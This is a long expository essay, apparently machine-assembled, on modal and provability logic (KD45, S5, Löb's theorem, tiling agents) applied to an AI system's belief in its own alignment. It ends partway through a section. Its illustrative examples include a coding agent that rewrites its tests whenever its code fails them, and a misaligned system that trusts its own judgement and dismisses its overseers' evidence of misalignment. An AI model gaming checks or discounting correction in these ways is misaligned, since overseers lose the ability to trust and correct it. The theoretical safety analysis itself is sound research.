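# Modal logic for reasoning about an AI system's belief in its own alignment

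## What the logic is for, and the terms it uses

Modal logic is the study of operators such as "necessarily", "the agent believes that" and "it is provable that". Each operator turns a sentence into a new sentence, and the rules of the logic determine which of the new sentences follow from which. An AI system is aligned, roughly, when it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. With an operator for belief and a letter for "this system is aligned", we can write "this system believes that it is aligned" as a short formula and use the rules to derive its consequences.

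A chatbot may tell a user that it is aligned. A more capable agent may act as if it were aligned, by carrying out a plan without asking for review or by copying its goals unchanged into its replacement. Modal logic can be used to study what else a system believes if it believes it is aligned, and whether that belief can be justified when the system has only its own judgement to check its judgement.

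Questions of this kind belong to agent foundations, a part of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically instead of experimenting on particular models. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), an early statement of the field's concerns from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about systems that outperform the best human minds at practically everything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain why such systems call for formal models. It is already hard to show that a system has some safe property, and for a highly capable agent one must also show that it will have no motive to remove the property later, by editing itself or manipulating the people around it.

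Experiments give weaker support to claims about AI safety than to claims in other fields. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page on which Demski describes his research to applicants for a mentoring programme, explains that intelligent agents can break patterns that previously held robustly, and often do so on purpose. The case for safety therefore has to rest on an argument with its assumptions written down. Demski grants that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions. Another MATS page describes the best existing arguments, both for danger and for safety, as still highly informal. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport concede that their theorems are still a long way from yielding much practical advice.

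### The box and possible worlds

The basic symbol is the box, □. For any sentence p, □p is a sentence read as "the system believes p", "the system knows p" or "the system can prove p", depending on the application. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), a survey of the modal logics of knowledge and belief, uses K or B with a subscript for the agent, but one box is enough for a single AI system. The other symbols come from ordinary logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ↔ for "if and only if", and ⊥ for a fixed contradiction. Boxes can nest, so □□p can mean "the system believes that it believes p".

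Let A be the sentence "this AI system is aligned". The logic treats A as an atom, a sentence with no inner structure, so the rules for the box are the same whatever definition of alignment one adopts. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that standard models assume the list of atoms covers everything the agent could consider. These models therefore don't apply to a system that has never conceived of some way of being misaligned.

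Possible worlds give the box its meaning. A world is one complete way things might be, and from each world certain worlds are *accessible*: the ones compatible with the information the agent has there. Then

> □p is true at a world w exactly when p is true at every world accessible from w.

In the encyclopedia's example, a woman named Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see into a yard. The yard contains a hen that never stops clucking and, possibly, a dog that never barks. Every world compatible with what she hears contains a hen, so she knows there is a hen. Only some of those worlds contain a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

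The same example works for an AI system if we change the atoms. Let m be "a human is reviewing this session", and suppose the system can read a flag that shows whether m is true but has no data bearing on A. Suppose also that A and m are both true. Two worlds are accessible, one with A and m, the other with ¬A and m. Since m is true at both, □m is true. A is true at only one of them, so □A and □¬A are both false, even though the system is aligned. If the second world stops being accessible, □A becomes true. The system's goals haven't changed, but it no longer treats ¬A as possible. A misaligned system could also believe that it is aligned. If the actual world has ¬A and m, and the only accessible world has A and m, then □A is true although A is false. A model of belief has to allow this case, which a model of knowledge has to exclude.

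### Axioms

Logicians make such choices by adopting axioms. Five of them, and one rule of inference, recur throughout the subject.

| Name | Formula | Applied to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| K | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | If it believes that aligned systems accept shutdown only if they accept audits, and believes that aligned systems accept shutdown, it believes that they accept audits. |
| T | □p → p | If it knows that it is aligned, it is aligned. |
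| D | □p → ¬□¬p | If it believes that it is aligned, it does not also believe that it is misaligned. |
| 4 | □p → □□p | If it believes that it is aligned, it believes that it believes so. |
| 5 | ¬□p → □¬□p | If it does not believe that it is aligned, it believes that it does not. |
| Necessitation | from a proof of p, infer □p | It believes whatever the logic proves, for instance that it is either aligned or not aligned. |

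The axioms are templates that hold for every sentence p, so we can substitute A for p without further argument.

Necessitation applies only to statements the logic proves. It does not allow the step from "p is true" to "the system believes p", because that would make the system omniscient. A designer who adds A to the logic as an axiom can derive □A by necessitation, but one who only supposes A for the sake of argument cannot.

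T separates knowledge from belief. It requires every world to be accessible from itself, a condition the misaligned system above did not meet. D is weaker and requires only that each world have some accessible world. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) calls KD45 (axioms K, D, 4 and 5) the standard logic of belief and S5 (K, T and 5, from which 4 follows) the standard logic of knowledge. Both also include the necessitation rule. He argues that both fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences.

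Philosophers dispute several of these principles even without self-reference. K and necessitation together make an agent believe every logical consequence of what it believes. People do not believe all such consequences. For example, the textbook *Logic 2* notes that someone can know the axioms of a mathematical theory without knowing all its theorems. It suggests reading the box as *implicit* knowledge, meaning whatever follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has noticed it. On this reading, □A can be true of a system that has never concluded A and would not report it if asked.

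People disagree about axiom 4 because they disagree about what knowledge requires. Some philosophers hold that an agent knows p only if it could not easily have been wrong about p. (They call this condition "safety", which is unrelated to AI safety.) Suppose a system knows it is aligned only if any slightly different training run would also have made it aligned. Every run close to the actual one might produce an aligned system, while some run close to one of *those* does not. Then the system can know that it is aligned without knowing that it knows. On a rival account, an agent knows p when conditions are normal and its state of belief guarantees p under normal conditions. *Logic 2* shows that axiom 4 holds on that account, so rejecting the axiom means rejecting that account of knowledge.

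Axiom 5 is harder to defend, at least for knowledge. *Logic 2* gives the counterexample of an agent with misleading evidence, which applies almost unchanged to alignment. A misaligned system could have excellent but misleading evidence that it is aligned. It does not know A, because A is false, but it takes itself to know A, so it does not know that it does not know A. Then ¬□A is true and □¬□A is false, which axiom 5 forbids. This case matters most to anyone worried about self-deceived AI systems, and S5 cannot represent it.

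### Theories that prove, reasoners that believe

The third reading of the box, "can prove", comes from mathematical logic. A *formal theory* starts from a list of axioms. A *proof* is a finite series of steps that follow from those axioms by fixed rules, and a computer can check it line by line. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

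A sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if a system is misaligned, a theory whose only special axiom is A is consistent but unsound, because A is false. An exercise in the textbook adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the enlarged theory is also consistent, but it proves a falsehood.

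An *inconsistent* theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent, so, as the textbook remarks, a theory's proof of its own consistency gives no reason to think it is consistent. Likewise, an inconsistent reasoner believes both that it is aligned and that it is not, so its belief that it is aligned, □A, carries no information.

The logician Raymond Smullyan connected provability to belief in *Logicians who reason about themselves*, a 1986 conference paper. Ahrenbach quotes him as finding "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. Under this parallel, "the theory proves p" becomes "the reasoner believes p". A consistent theory then corresponds to a reasoner that never believes a contradiction, and a sound theory to one whose beliefs are all true. Kurt Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "this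 sentence is not provable", becomes "the reasoner does not believe this sentence".

Reasoners and theories are parallel because they share laws. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three conditions that provability in Peano arithmetic satisfies, which in box notation are necessitation, K and axiom 4. Any theorem that rests only on these three and the existence of suitable self-referential sentences holds for both reasoners and theories. Provability is also a good starting point because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single clear meaning, while philosophers still argue about knowledge. However, T, the least controversial axiom for knowledge, here means that whatever the theory proves is true, and a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove every instance of that claim about itself.

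*Languages with Self Reference II*, a 1988 AI paper, observes that a theory of an agent's beliefs can play two roles. Its theorems may be the agent's own conclusions or those of someone else reasoning about the agent, typically the developer in the case of an AI system. If the developer's theory proves □A, the developer has shown that the system believes itself aligned. If the system's own theory proves A, the system has concluded that it is aligned. The first result doesn't show that the system is aligned, and the second does so only if the system's theory is sound.

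### Four claims that sound alike

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Abram Demski gives names to four things one can assert about a sentence and a believer. He is writing about sentences in general. With A in place of his variable, they are:

- **Reality**, A: the system is aligned.
- **Belief**, □A: the system believes that it is aligned.
- **Reliability**, □A → A: if the system believes that it is aligned, it is.
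- **Trust**, □(□A → A): the system believes that its belief in its alignment is reliable.

A system can be aligned without believing that it is. For example, if a calendar assistant books exactly the meetings its users want but has no representation of its own goals, then A is true of it and □A is false.

The next example is a coding agent whose reviewers praised its work throughout training. It has concluded from the praise that it is aligned, but it rewrites the tests whenever its code fails them. The agent believes it is aligned when it is not, so □A is true, A is false, and reliability fails.

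A warehouse controller illustrates reliability. It can come to believe A only by receiving a certificate from an outside auditor who never certifies a misaligned system. The auditor has not come yet, so the controller does not believe that it is aligned, and perhaps it isn't, but □A → A is still true of it. The formula rules out only the case where a system believes it is aligned and is not, so it is easy to satisfy. The calendar assistant also satisfies it, because it has no belief that could be wrong. A developer wants the auditor to ensure that the conditional holds in every situation the controller might end up in, which is a much stronger condition than its being true today.

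Finally, a translation system has read the auditor's record and accepts it. It believes that if it ever comes to believe A, A will be true, but it has no opinion on A yet. This is trust without belief, and without any guarantee of reliability, since the auditor may be taking bribes. Trust without belief is unremarkable in everyday reasoning. As Demski says, a person can think their belief about something is very probably accurate without thinking the thing itself is probable. If the box means "can prove", Löb's theorem rules out trust without belief, because a theory that proves "if A is provable, then A" also proves A.

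Conversely, believing A implies trusting that belief. Given K and necessitation, an agent that believes A also believes every conditional that ends in A, including □A → A. Demski calls this the trivial case of trust. So the coding agent that rewrites its tests fully trusts its belief that it is aligned. It would vouch for its own judgement if asked, but this would be worthless as evidence that it is aligned.

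Most of the confusion comes from treating these claims as interchangeable. When a system says "I am aligned", the user has at best evidence of □A, and needs reliability to infer A from □A. If the system also defends its own judgement, that is evidence of trust, which does not establish reliability.

Not everyone uses these labels in the same way. One commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* would call □x → x "hope" instead of reliability, since an agent can make the conditional true by bringing x about once it believes x. A belief can be reliable in this way without tracking any independent fact. The commenter adds that if x is something bad, the result is harmful fatalism. "Trust" also has a second meaning in the literature. For Demski and colleagues, one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. An agent could have this attitude, which concerns its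 preferences, without having the belief □(□A → A), and vice versa.

### A short history

The mathematics is much older than its application to AI. In 1931 Gödel announced that no consistent theory of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is itself provable, and Martin Löb's 1955 answer contained the theorem that now bears his name. G. H. von Wright (1951) and Jaakko Hintikka (1962) founded the modal logic of knowledge and belief. Logicians began to treat provability itself as a modal operator in the early 1970s, and Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that one modal system, GL (for Gödel and Löb), captures every general fact about provability in theories such as Peano arithmetic. Smullyan joined the two traditions in 1986. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the mathematics to AI in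 *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The paper models agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves, and describes the "Löbian obstacle", the difficulty such an agent has in proving that its successor's proofs can be trusted. Stuart Armstrong noted in the same year that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on that remark in *Understanding Trust* and sketched first positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and, according to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski's larger aim is to work out when humans can justifiably trust AI systems. He begins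 with the simpler case of an agent that has only itself to trust, and finds it already difficult.

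## Writing "the AI believes it is aligned" as a formula

The formula □A does not specify which attitude the box stands for or which claim about the system A stands for. These choices affect each other. If the box means "can prove", for example, A has to be precise enough to prove.

### Readings of the box

If we interpret the box with possible worlds, K and necessitation always hold. Whether the other axioms hold depends on which worlds are accessible from which, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the matching conditions. Axiom 4 requires that any world reachable in two steps also be reachable in one. Axiom 5 requires that if two worlds are accessible from a third, each is accessible from the other. The two may be the same world, so axiom 5 also requires that every world accessible from any world be accessible from itself.

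| Reading | Axioms | What □A says | In its favour | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (S5) | K, T, 5 | The system's information rules out every way of being misaligned. | Simple models, with a clear link between information and knowledge | No false beliefs, and the system always knows what it does not know |
| Knowledge (S4) | K, T, 4 | The system knows A, or could come to know it from what it knows now. | A deceived system may be unaware that it lacks knowledge | Still no false beliefs |
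| Belief (KD45) | K, D, 4, 5 | The system is certain that it is aligned. | A misaligned system can believe A | Perfect insight into its own beliefs, and no doubt about their truth |
| Provability (GL) | K and □(□p → p) → □p | The system's theory proves A. | One exact meaning, and no contradiction from self-reference | Evidence short of proof counts for nothing |
| High probability | D, but not K | The system gives A a probability of at least t, where t is above ½. | Room for doubt | Beliefs do not add up: the system can believe p and believe q without believing both together |

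S5 suits questions about what follows from a system's information. If a system would have received the same data whether or not it was aligned, it does not know A, however confident it is. Halpern notes in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996) that researchers in distributed systems and game theory routinely use S5.

Hintikka preferred something close to S4. He rejected axiom 5 because learning makes access between worlds one-way. Before an audit, a system can regard its better-informed later state as possible, but after the audit the earlier state no longer fits what it knows. He kept axiom 4 because he thought anyone who claims to know p is committed to p whatever they learn later. But S4 includes axiom T, so describing a misaligned system that believes it is aligned requires a separate operator for belief.

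KD45 can describe such a system. *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* identifies certainty with probability 1 and shows that, given one fixed assignment of probabilities, KD45 is a complete set of axioms for it. An agent can then be wrongly certain only at worlds whose total probability is 0, so a misaligned system that believes A in this sense assigns probability 0 to its actual situation. If every world has a positive probability, false certainty is impossible and the logic becomes S5.

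A lower threshold leaves room for error, but K fails. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that threshold belief still satisfies D and necessitation, and that an agent who believes p also believes anything that follows from p alone. But an agent can believe two claims without believing their conjunction. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, A is the conjunction of ten independent requirements, and the system assigns probability 0.95 to meeting each one. It believes that it meets each requirement, but the probability that it meets all ten is about 0.6, so it does not believe A. Standard possible-worlds models always satisfy K, so they can't represent this system.

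GL differs from the other logics. Ahrenbach remarks that it models an agent embedded in the world of mathematical knowledge rather than a person dealing with their surroundings. Under this reading, good behaviour in a million test sessions makes no difference to □A unless the system's theory proves A from it.

Halpern thinks no single notion of knowledge is right for every application. For a system's belief in its own alignment, KD45 is the natural place to start, because it allows that belief to be false.

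### A misaligned system that trusts its own judgement

This example has two worlds. The system is misaligned in w, the actual world, and aligned in v. From each world, only v is accessible.

| | A | □A | □A → A (reliability) | □(□A → A) (trust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | false | true | false | true |
| v | true | true | true | true |

The system believes A at w because A is true at v, the only world accessible from w. Since A is false at w, reliability fails there. But reliability holds at v, so at w the system also believes that its belief in A is reliable. It is wrong about both its alignment and its judgement. The model satisfies KD45 because each world has an accessible world, any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one, and v is accessible from itself. Halpern uses the same pair of worlds as his example of a false belief.

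Making A false at v as well does not remove the trust. The system no longer believes A, but □A is false at v, so □A → A is still true there and the system at w still believes the conditional. Ahrenbach uses this second model for a different purpose, to show that Löb's theorem does not hold in a logic he proposes.

In fact no KD45 model makes trust fail, whichever sentence we put in place of A. The proof has two cases.

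1. Suppose □A is true. This is the trivial case of trust, which needs only K and necessitation.
2. Suppose □A is false. By axiom 5 the system believes ¬□A. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so ¬□A also implies □A → A, and again the system believes □A → A.

The accessibility conditions give the same result. Under axiom 5, every accessible world is accessible from itself, so in every situation the system regards as possible, any belief it holds there is true. Ahrenbach reports the same theorem for an early logic of knowledge and belief by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann.

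In the second case, this expresses very little confidence. A system with no opinion about A accepts "if I believe A, then A" only because it believes that it does not believe A. A developer would want to know whether the system would be right if another month of training led it to believe A, but the conditional is only about the system's present state.

In another respect, the theorem requires far more confidence than sensible people have, since they expect to be wrong about something. A KD45 system never considers "I believe that I am aligned, and I am not" possible, even when this is true. The same holds for all its other beliefs, and K lets it combine any finite number of these claims, so it believes that any finite list of its beliefs is free of error.

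Without axiom 5, trust can fail only when a system does not believe A and has not noticed that it doesn't. The first case uses only K and necessitation, so in any logic with both, a system that believes A still trusts that belief. To describe a system that believes it is aligned but allows that it may be wrong, we have to give up K, as the threshold reading does, or weaken what "believes" means in some other way.

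### Believing that one knows

One might instead leave the belief operator unchanged and add a knowledge operator, so that the system can be certain of A without claiming to know A. Robert Stalnaker also combines the two operators in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), but he takes belief to be subjective certainty and therefore assumes that believing something implies believing that one knows it.

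Let ■p mean "the system knows p" and keep □p for "the system believes p". Stalnaker's knowledge operator obeys S4. The following axioms connect it with belief:

- ■p → □p: what the system knows, it believes.
- □p → ■□p and ¬□p → ■¬□p: the system knows what it believes and what it does not.
- □p → □■p: if the system believes p, it believes that it knows p.
- □p → ¬□¬p: this is axiom D.

From these axioms, *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* derives an exact definition of belief in terms of knowledge, □p ↔ ¬■¬■p. Suppose the system believes A. Then it believes that it knows A, so by D it does not believe that it fails to know A. Since knowledge implies belief, it also does not know that it fails to know A. For the other direction, suppose the system does not know that it fails to know A. Since knowledge implies belief, it also does not know that it fails to believe A. But the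 system always knows when it lacks a belief, so it must believe A.

The same paper proves that the logic of belief inside Stalnaker's system is exactly KD45, even if we drop axiom 4 for knowledge. Everything in the two-world example therefore still holds, including trust. The misaligned system at w now also believes that it knows it is aligned.

Stalnaker does not accept axiom 5 for knowledge, and he has little choice, because adding it would imply that any system that believes it is aligned is aligned. Halpern gives the argument, which is originally due to Wolfgang Lenzen. With A in place of Halpern's variable, suppose a system believes A and A is false. The system believes that it knows A. But it doesn't know A, because A is false. By axiom 5, it then knows that it doesn't know A. It believes whatever it knows, so it also believes that it doesn't know A. D rules out holding both beliefs,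 so the system cannot believe A when A is false.

A developer who used these axioms could therefore infer A from □A without ever inspecting the system. This conclusion is an artefact of the model, although each axiom looks harmless and Halpern notes that knowledge implying belief has usually seemed the least controversial of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, removing any one of the four principles (axiom 5 for knowledge, D for belief, ■p → □p and □p → □■p) blocks it. Kraus and Lehmann gave up □p → □■p. Halpern shows that all four can be kept by assuming ■p → □p only for sentences that contain neither ■ nor □, but he is most sympathetic to Kraus and Lehmann's approach because it makes situations easier to model.

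The axiom □A → □■A seems ill-suited to a system that is meant to stay open to correction. If such a system believes A, the axiom implies that it also believes it knows A. When its overseers report signs of misalignment, it would then have to regard those signs as misleading. Ahrenbach calls the axiom "Overconfident Belief" and argues that a realistic rational agent should not think that all its beliefs are knowledge. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* calls it probably the most controversial axiom in Stalnaker's system, but defends it as a description of one very strong kind of belief among many.

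There is also an argument for the axiom. By Stalnaker's definition of belief, a system that learns that it does *not* know A can no longer believe A. Its overseers can therefore end that belief without showing that the system is misaligned, by convincing it that its evidence falls short of knowledge, for example because a misaligned system would also have passed the same tests. A system without the axiom could accept this point and remain certain of A.

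Ahrenbach's own replacement is □p → ¬□¬■p, which lets the system believe A only if it does not believe that it fails to know A. This keeps the advantage just described, since a system convinced that it does not know A must give up believing A. It also allows the system to suspect that it is merely lucky to be right. However, belief still obeys K and necessitation, so A is true at every world the system regards as possible. The system can therefore doubt whether its belief counts as knowledge, but not whether the belief is true.

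Removing Stalnaker's axiom is therefore not enough to make a system that believes A seriously consider that it might be misaligned. A system certain of its own alignment might still accept correction if A includes accepting correction. Its openness then comes from the content of A, and the choice of logic for the box matters less.

### What the letter A stands for

If A is an atom, the logic contains nothing about behaviour. We can derive what the system believes about its belief in A, but not that the system will refuse a harmful request or even answer a question. Conclusions about behaviour need an extra premise, such as "aligned systems accept audits", and their behavioural content then comes entirely from that premise.

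Every theorem remains a theorem when we replace A with ¬A, which shows how little the atom contains. For example, KD45 proves that the system trusts its belief that it is aligned, and the same proof works for a belief that it is misaligned. Two developers who disagree about whether an aligned system should obey its user or protect them will write the same formula □A and derive the same theorems, because they disagree about what A means, which the logic doesn't specify.

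**A as a specification of behaviour.** The simplest way to give A some content is to number the programs and choose a specification S, a condition that an action in a given situation either meets or does not. Write n(x) for what program n does in situation x. Then define

> Aₙ: for every situation x, the action n(x) satisfies S in x.

Under this definition, a system that believes Aₙ also believes, for any particular situation, that program n's action there satisfies S. If the system comes to believe that program n once violated S, it believes ¬Aₙ by K, and by D it cannot go on believing Aₙ. A record of good actions cannot confirm Aₙ in a similar way, since any number of them is compatible with a later violation. A proof about the program's code could establish Aₙ, which is why this definition suits GL.

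In this formula, questions about values become questions about how to define S. The online discussion post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses the specification "always say yes to chocolate", which keeps the logic easy to see because anyone can check whether a program said yes. A proof of Aₙ is only as useful as the S it contains, and nobody has a comparably exact S for "does what its users intend".

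**A with a condition on successors.** A program might satisfy S in every situation and then hand over to a replacement that does not. Unless S covers the handover, Aₙ stays true. We could therefore require more:

> Gₙ: program n always says yes to chocolate, and it accepts program m as a successor only if Gₘ.

Gₙ implies that every successor program n accepts is good, and so is every successor those programs accept, however long the chain. A system that believes Gₙ and believes that program n would accept m also believes Gₘ. If the system believes it is aligned, it must therefore believe the same of programs that may not exist yet, so it needs correspondingly stronger grounds for believing in its own alignment.

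The definition has a gap, because G appears on both sides. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a later post about the same kind of agent, notes that a recursive definition like this one has to be grounded somehow. For a program that always says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself, the definition reduces to "it is good if and only if it is good", which holds whether or not the program is good. One repair is to call a program good when no chain of accepted successors leads to a program that refuses chocolate. The self-copying program then counts as good.

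*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program X, credited to someone named Wei, that avoids the circle in a different way. X always says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y as a successor exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would accept. The second condition compares the successors X and Y accept, without referring to goodness.

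If Peano arithmetic is sound, this is enough. Any Y that X accepts answers yes to chocolate. Any Z that Y accepts is also on X's list, so Z answers yes too and accepts only programs on X's list. The same holds for every later program in the chain. We are making this argument about X from outside.

The content of A also affects which axioms are safe. Halpern's repair of the combined logic restricts the axiom that knowledge implies belief to sentences without boxes, so the axiom still applies if A is an atom. But if A means that the system accepts only those successors it *believes* to be aligned, A contains a box, and the logic doesn't guarantee that a system that knows A believes it.

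### "Program n is aligned" and "I am aligned"

The sentence Aₙ is about a program identified by its number, so a system can believe Aₙ without knowing that it is program n. The philosopher John Perry made the general problem famous in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess, and found that he was that shopper. According to *Perry*, a student handout by Cohen (2008), he believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he kept walking. He changed what he was doing when he acquired a new belief, "I am making a mess".

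The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines beliefs of this second kind as beliefs about one's position in the world, rather than about what the world is like in itself. Ordinary possible worlds do not capture them. David Lewis proposed modelling them with pairs, each containing a world and an individual in it.

Suppose a company runs programs 7 and 8, and an audit has correctly found that 7 is aligned and 8 is not. One of the programs has read the audit but cannot tell which program it is. Its information is compatible with only one world but with two pairs, one combining that world with program 7 as "I" and the other combining it with program 8 as "I". "Program 7 is aligned" is true at both pairs, so the system believes it. "I am aligned" is true at only one, so the system does not believe it. If the system is program 8, it may firmly believe that program 8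 should stop work until someone repairs it, yet keep working because it does not know that it is program 8.

The missing premise is "I am program 7". From that and A₇, "I am aligned" follows by K. But program 8 could mistakenly believe the same premise, perhaps because of a mislabelled configuration file. It would then conclude that it is aligned while all its beliefs about the alignment of programs 7 and 8 are true, so checking the audit again would not reveal the error.

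The formula □A leaves out this step. The box represents what the system believes, and A is about that same system, but the notation doesn't show whether the system recognises that A is about itself. In the formal work on successors, the designer supplies this link. The agent's code can refer to itself, and the designer connects the result of the agent's proof search directly to its actions. Such an agent can act on "program n's action satisfies S" without believing that it is program n. A system that learns about itself from documents, as program 8 did, has to recognise on its own that they describe it.

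## Checking that the logic stays consistent when the AI can reason about its own beliefs

The two-world model of a misaligned system that trusts its own judgement satisfies every axiom of KD45, so the axioms are consistent. But the sentences in that model contain only atoms, connectives and boxes. An agent whose code can refer to itself can also form a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". Several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when their axioms apply to sentences like that, and a developer would learn nothing from a derivation in an inconsistent logic.

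### How a sentence comes to refer to itself

Arithmetic is about whole numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can be about sentences only if each sentence has a number. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, explains the usual method, which gives every string of symbols a code number. A computer can check whether a list of formulas is a proof, and any reasonably strong theory of arithmetic can express what a computer can check. The theory can therefore express "number n codes a proof of sentence number m". Sentence number m is provable when such an n exists.

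The *diagonal lemma* supplies the self-reference. For any property F that the theory can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves G ↔ F(g), where g is the code number of G itself. To see how this works, suppose the following formula, which has a blank marked x, is formula number 52. (Real code numbers are enormous.)

> The system does not believe the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with the number x.

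Now fill the blank with 52:

> The system does not believe the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number 52 with the number 52.

Carrying out the instruction in this sentence produces the same sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when the system does not believe it. The sentence contains instructions for building itself rather than a copy of itself, since no finite string can contain itself as a smaller part. Filling in the blank is a computation, so the theory can prove what the result is, and can therefore prove that the sentence is equivalent to the claim that the system does not believe it.

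If we start instead from "If the system believes the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with the number x, then it is aligned", the same steps produce a sentence ψ with

> ψ ↔ (□ψ → A).

In words, ψ is "if the system believes this sentence, then it is aligned". The online post *A proof of inner Löb's theorem* builds ψ by quining, the self-reference technique programmers use to write programs that print their own source code.

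A designer could try to build a system that cannot form such sentences. *Languages with Self Reference II*, by Donald Perlis, argues that this would be too limiting, because the abilities needed to form them are also used in ordinary conversation. To understand "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have known who you meant", one has to refer to a sentence and to the result of replacing a word in it.

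### Löb's theorem

Here □A means that the system's theory proves A. By Löb's theorem, if the theory proves □A → A, which means that A is true if the theory proves it, then the theory proves A. The proof uses necessitation, K, axiom 4 and a sentence ψ for which the theory proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A).

| Line | The theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → A) | line 1 |
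| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → A)) | necessitation, line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → A) | K, line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) | K, line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | axiom 4 |
| 7 | □ψ → □A | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | the assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → A | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | necessitation, line 10 |
| 12 | A | lines 9 and 11 |

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this with Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim at all. Take a sentence S that reads "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Suppose S is true. Then what S says holds, so there is a Santa Claus. This shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus. That is just what S says, so S is true and there is a Santa Claus. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The paradox cannot arise in arithmetic, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. But arithmetic can define provability, so Löb's proof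 works.

The textbook does not mention alignment, but the proof works for any sentence, so we can let A be "I am aligned". Suppose a developer wants the system to act on its own proofs and adds □A → A to its theory as an axiom. The axiom only asserts that a proof of alignment would be correct, but it lets the system prove in twelve lines that it is aligned, without using any fact about its training, code or behaviour. If the system is misaligned, the developer has added a false axiom, because □A is now true and A is false.

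The proof also works for ¬A. If a developer adds both □A → A and □¬A → ¬A, hoping the system will accept whichever verdict it reaches, the system will prove both A and ¬A.

In these axioms, the box stands for proof in the theory that already includes them. Adding axioms stating that proofs in the *old* theory are correct is safe if the old theory is sound. The chapter describes a sequence of this kind for set theory, where each new theory adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. The sequence can continue indefinitely, and if set theory is sound, no theory in it proves its own consistency.

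Ahrenbach proves a single formula, □(□A → A) → □A, by carrying out Löb's steps inside the box. This formula is the characteristic axiom of GL, and in the terms used for the four claims, it means that trust implies belief.

### What a consistent system cannot prove about itself

Let A be the contradiction ⊥. The conditional □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, "the theory does not prove a contradiction". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this conditional also proves ⊥. So a consistent theory that meets Löb's conditions cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel's own argument used a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable" in place of ψ.

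A similar argument shows that a consistent system of this kind can never prove that it has no proof of its own alignment, even if it has none. Suppose its theory proves ¬□A, "I have no proof that I am aligned". ¬□A implies □A → A, so the theory proves that as well. By Löb's theorem it then proves A, and by necessitation □A, which contradicts ¬□A. Developers who reason in a stronger theory may be able to prove that the system has no such proof.

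### Ahrenbach's crashes and his replacement logics

So far the box has meant proof, but Ahrenbach applies the same reasoning to knowledge and belief. He lists four *Löb conditions* that together yield Löb's theorem for an operator: a self-referential sentence like ψ, axiom K, axiom 4 and necessitation. Nearly every logic of knowledge or belief has K and necessitation, and he thinks any advanced artificial agent will be able to reason about self-referential sentences. The logics therefore differ on axiom 4.

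A logic *crashes*, in his terminology, if it proves Löb's theorem for an operator whose accessibility relation is reflexive (the condition for axiom T) or serial (the condition for D). The contradiction takes four steps:

1. By D, the system does not believe a contradiction: ¬□⊥.
2. This is the same as □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By necessitation, the system believes it: □(□⊥ → ⊥).
4. By Löb's theorem, □⊥, which contradicts the first step.

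S4, S5, KD45 and the logic of Kraus and Lehmann all meet the definition. S4 and S5 prove T and axiom 4, and KD45 has D and axiom 4. In Kraus and Lehmann's logic, the knowledge operator crashes because it is an S5 operator, and the belief operator crashes because it satisfies D and axiom 4. It satisfies axiom 4 because the agent knows what it believes and believes what it knows.

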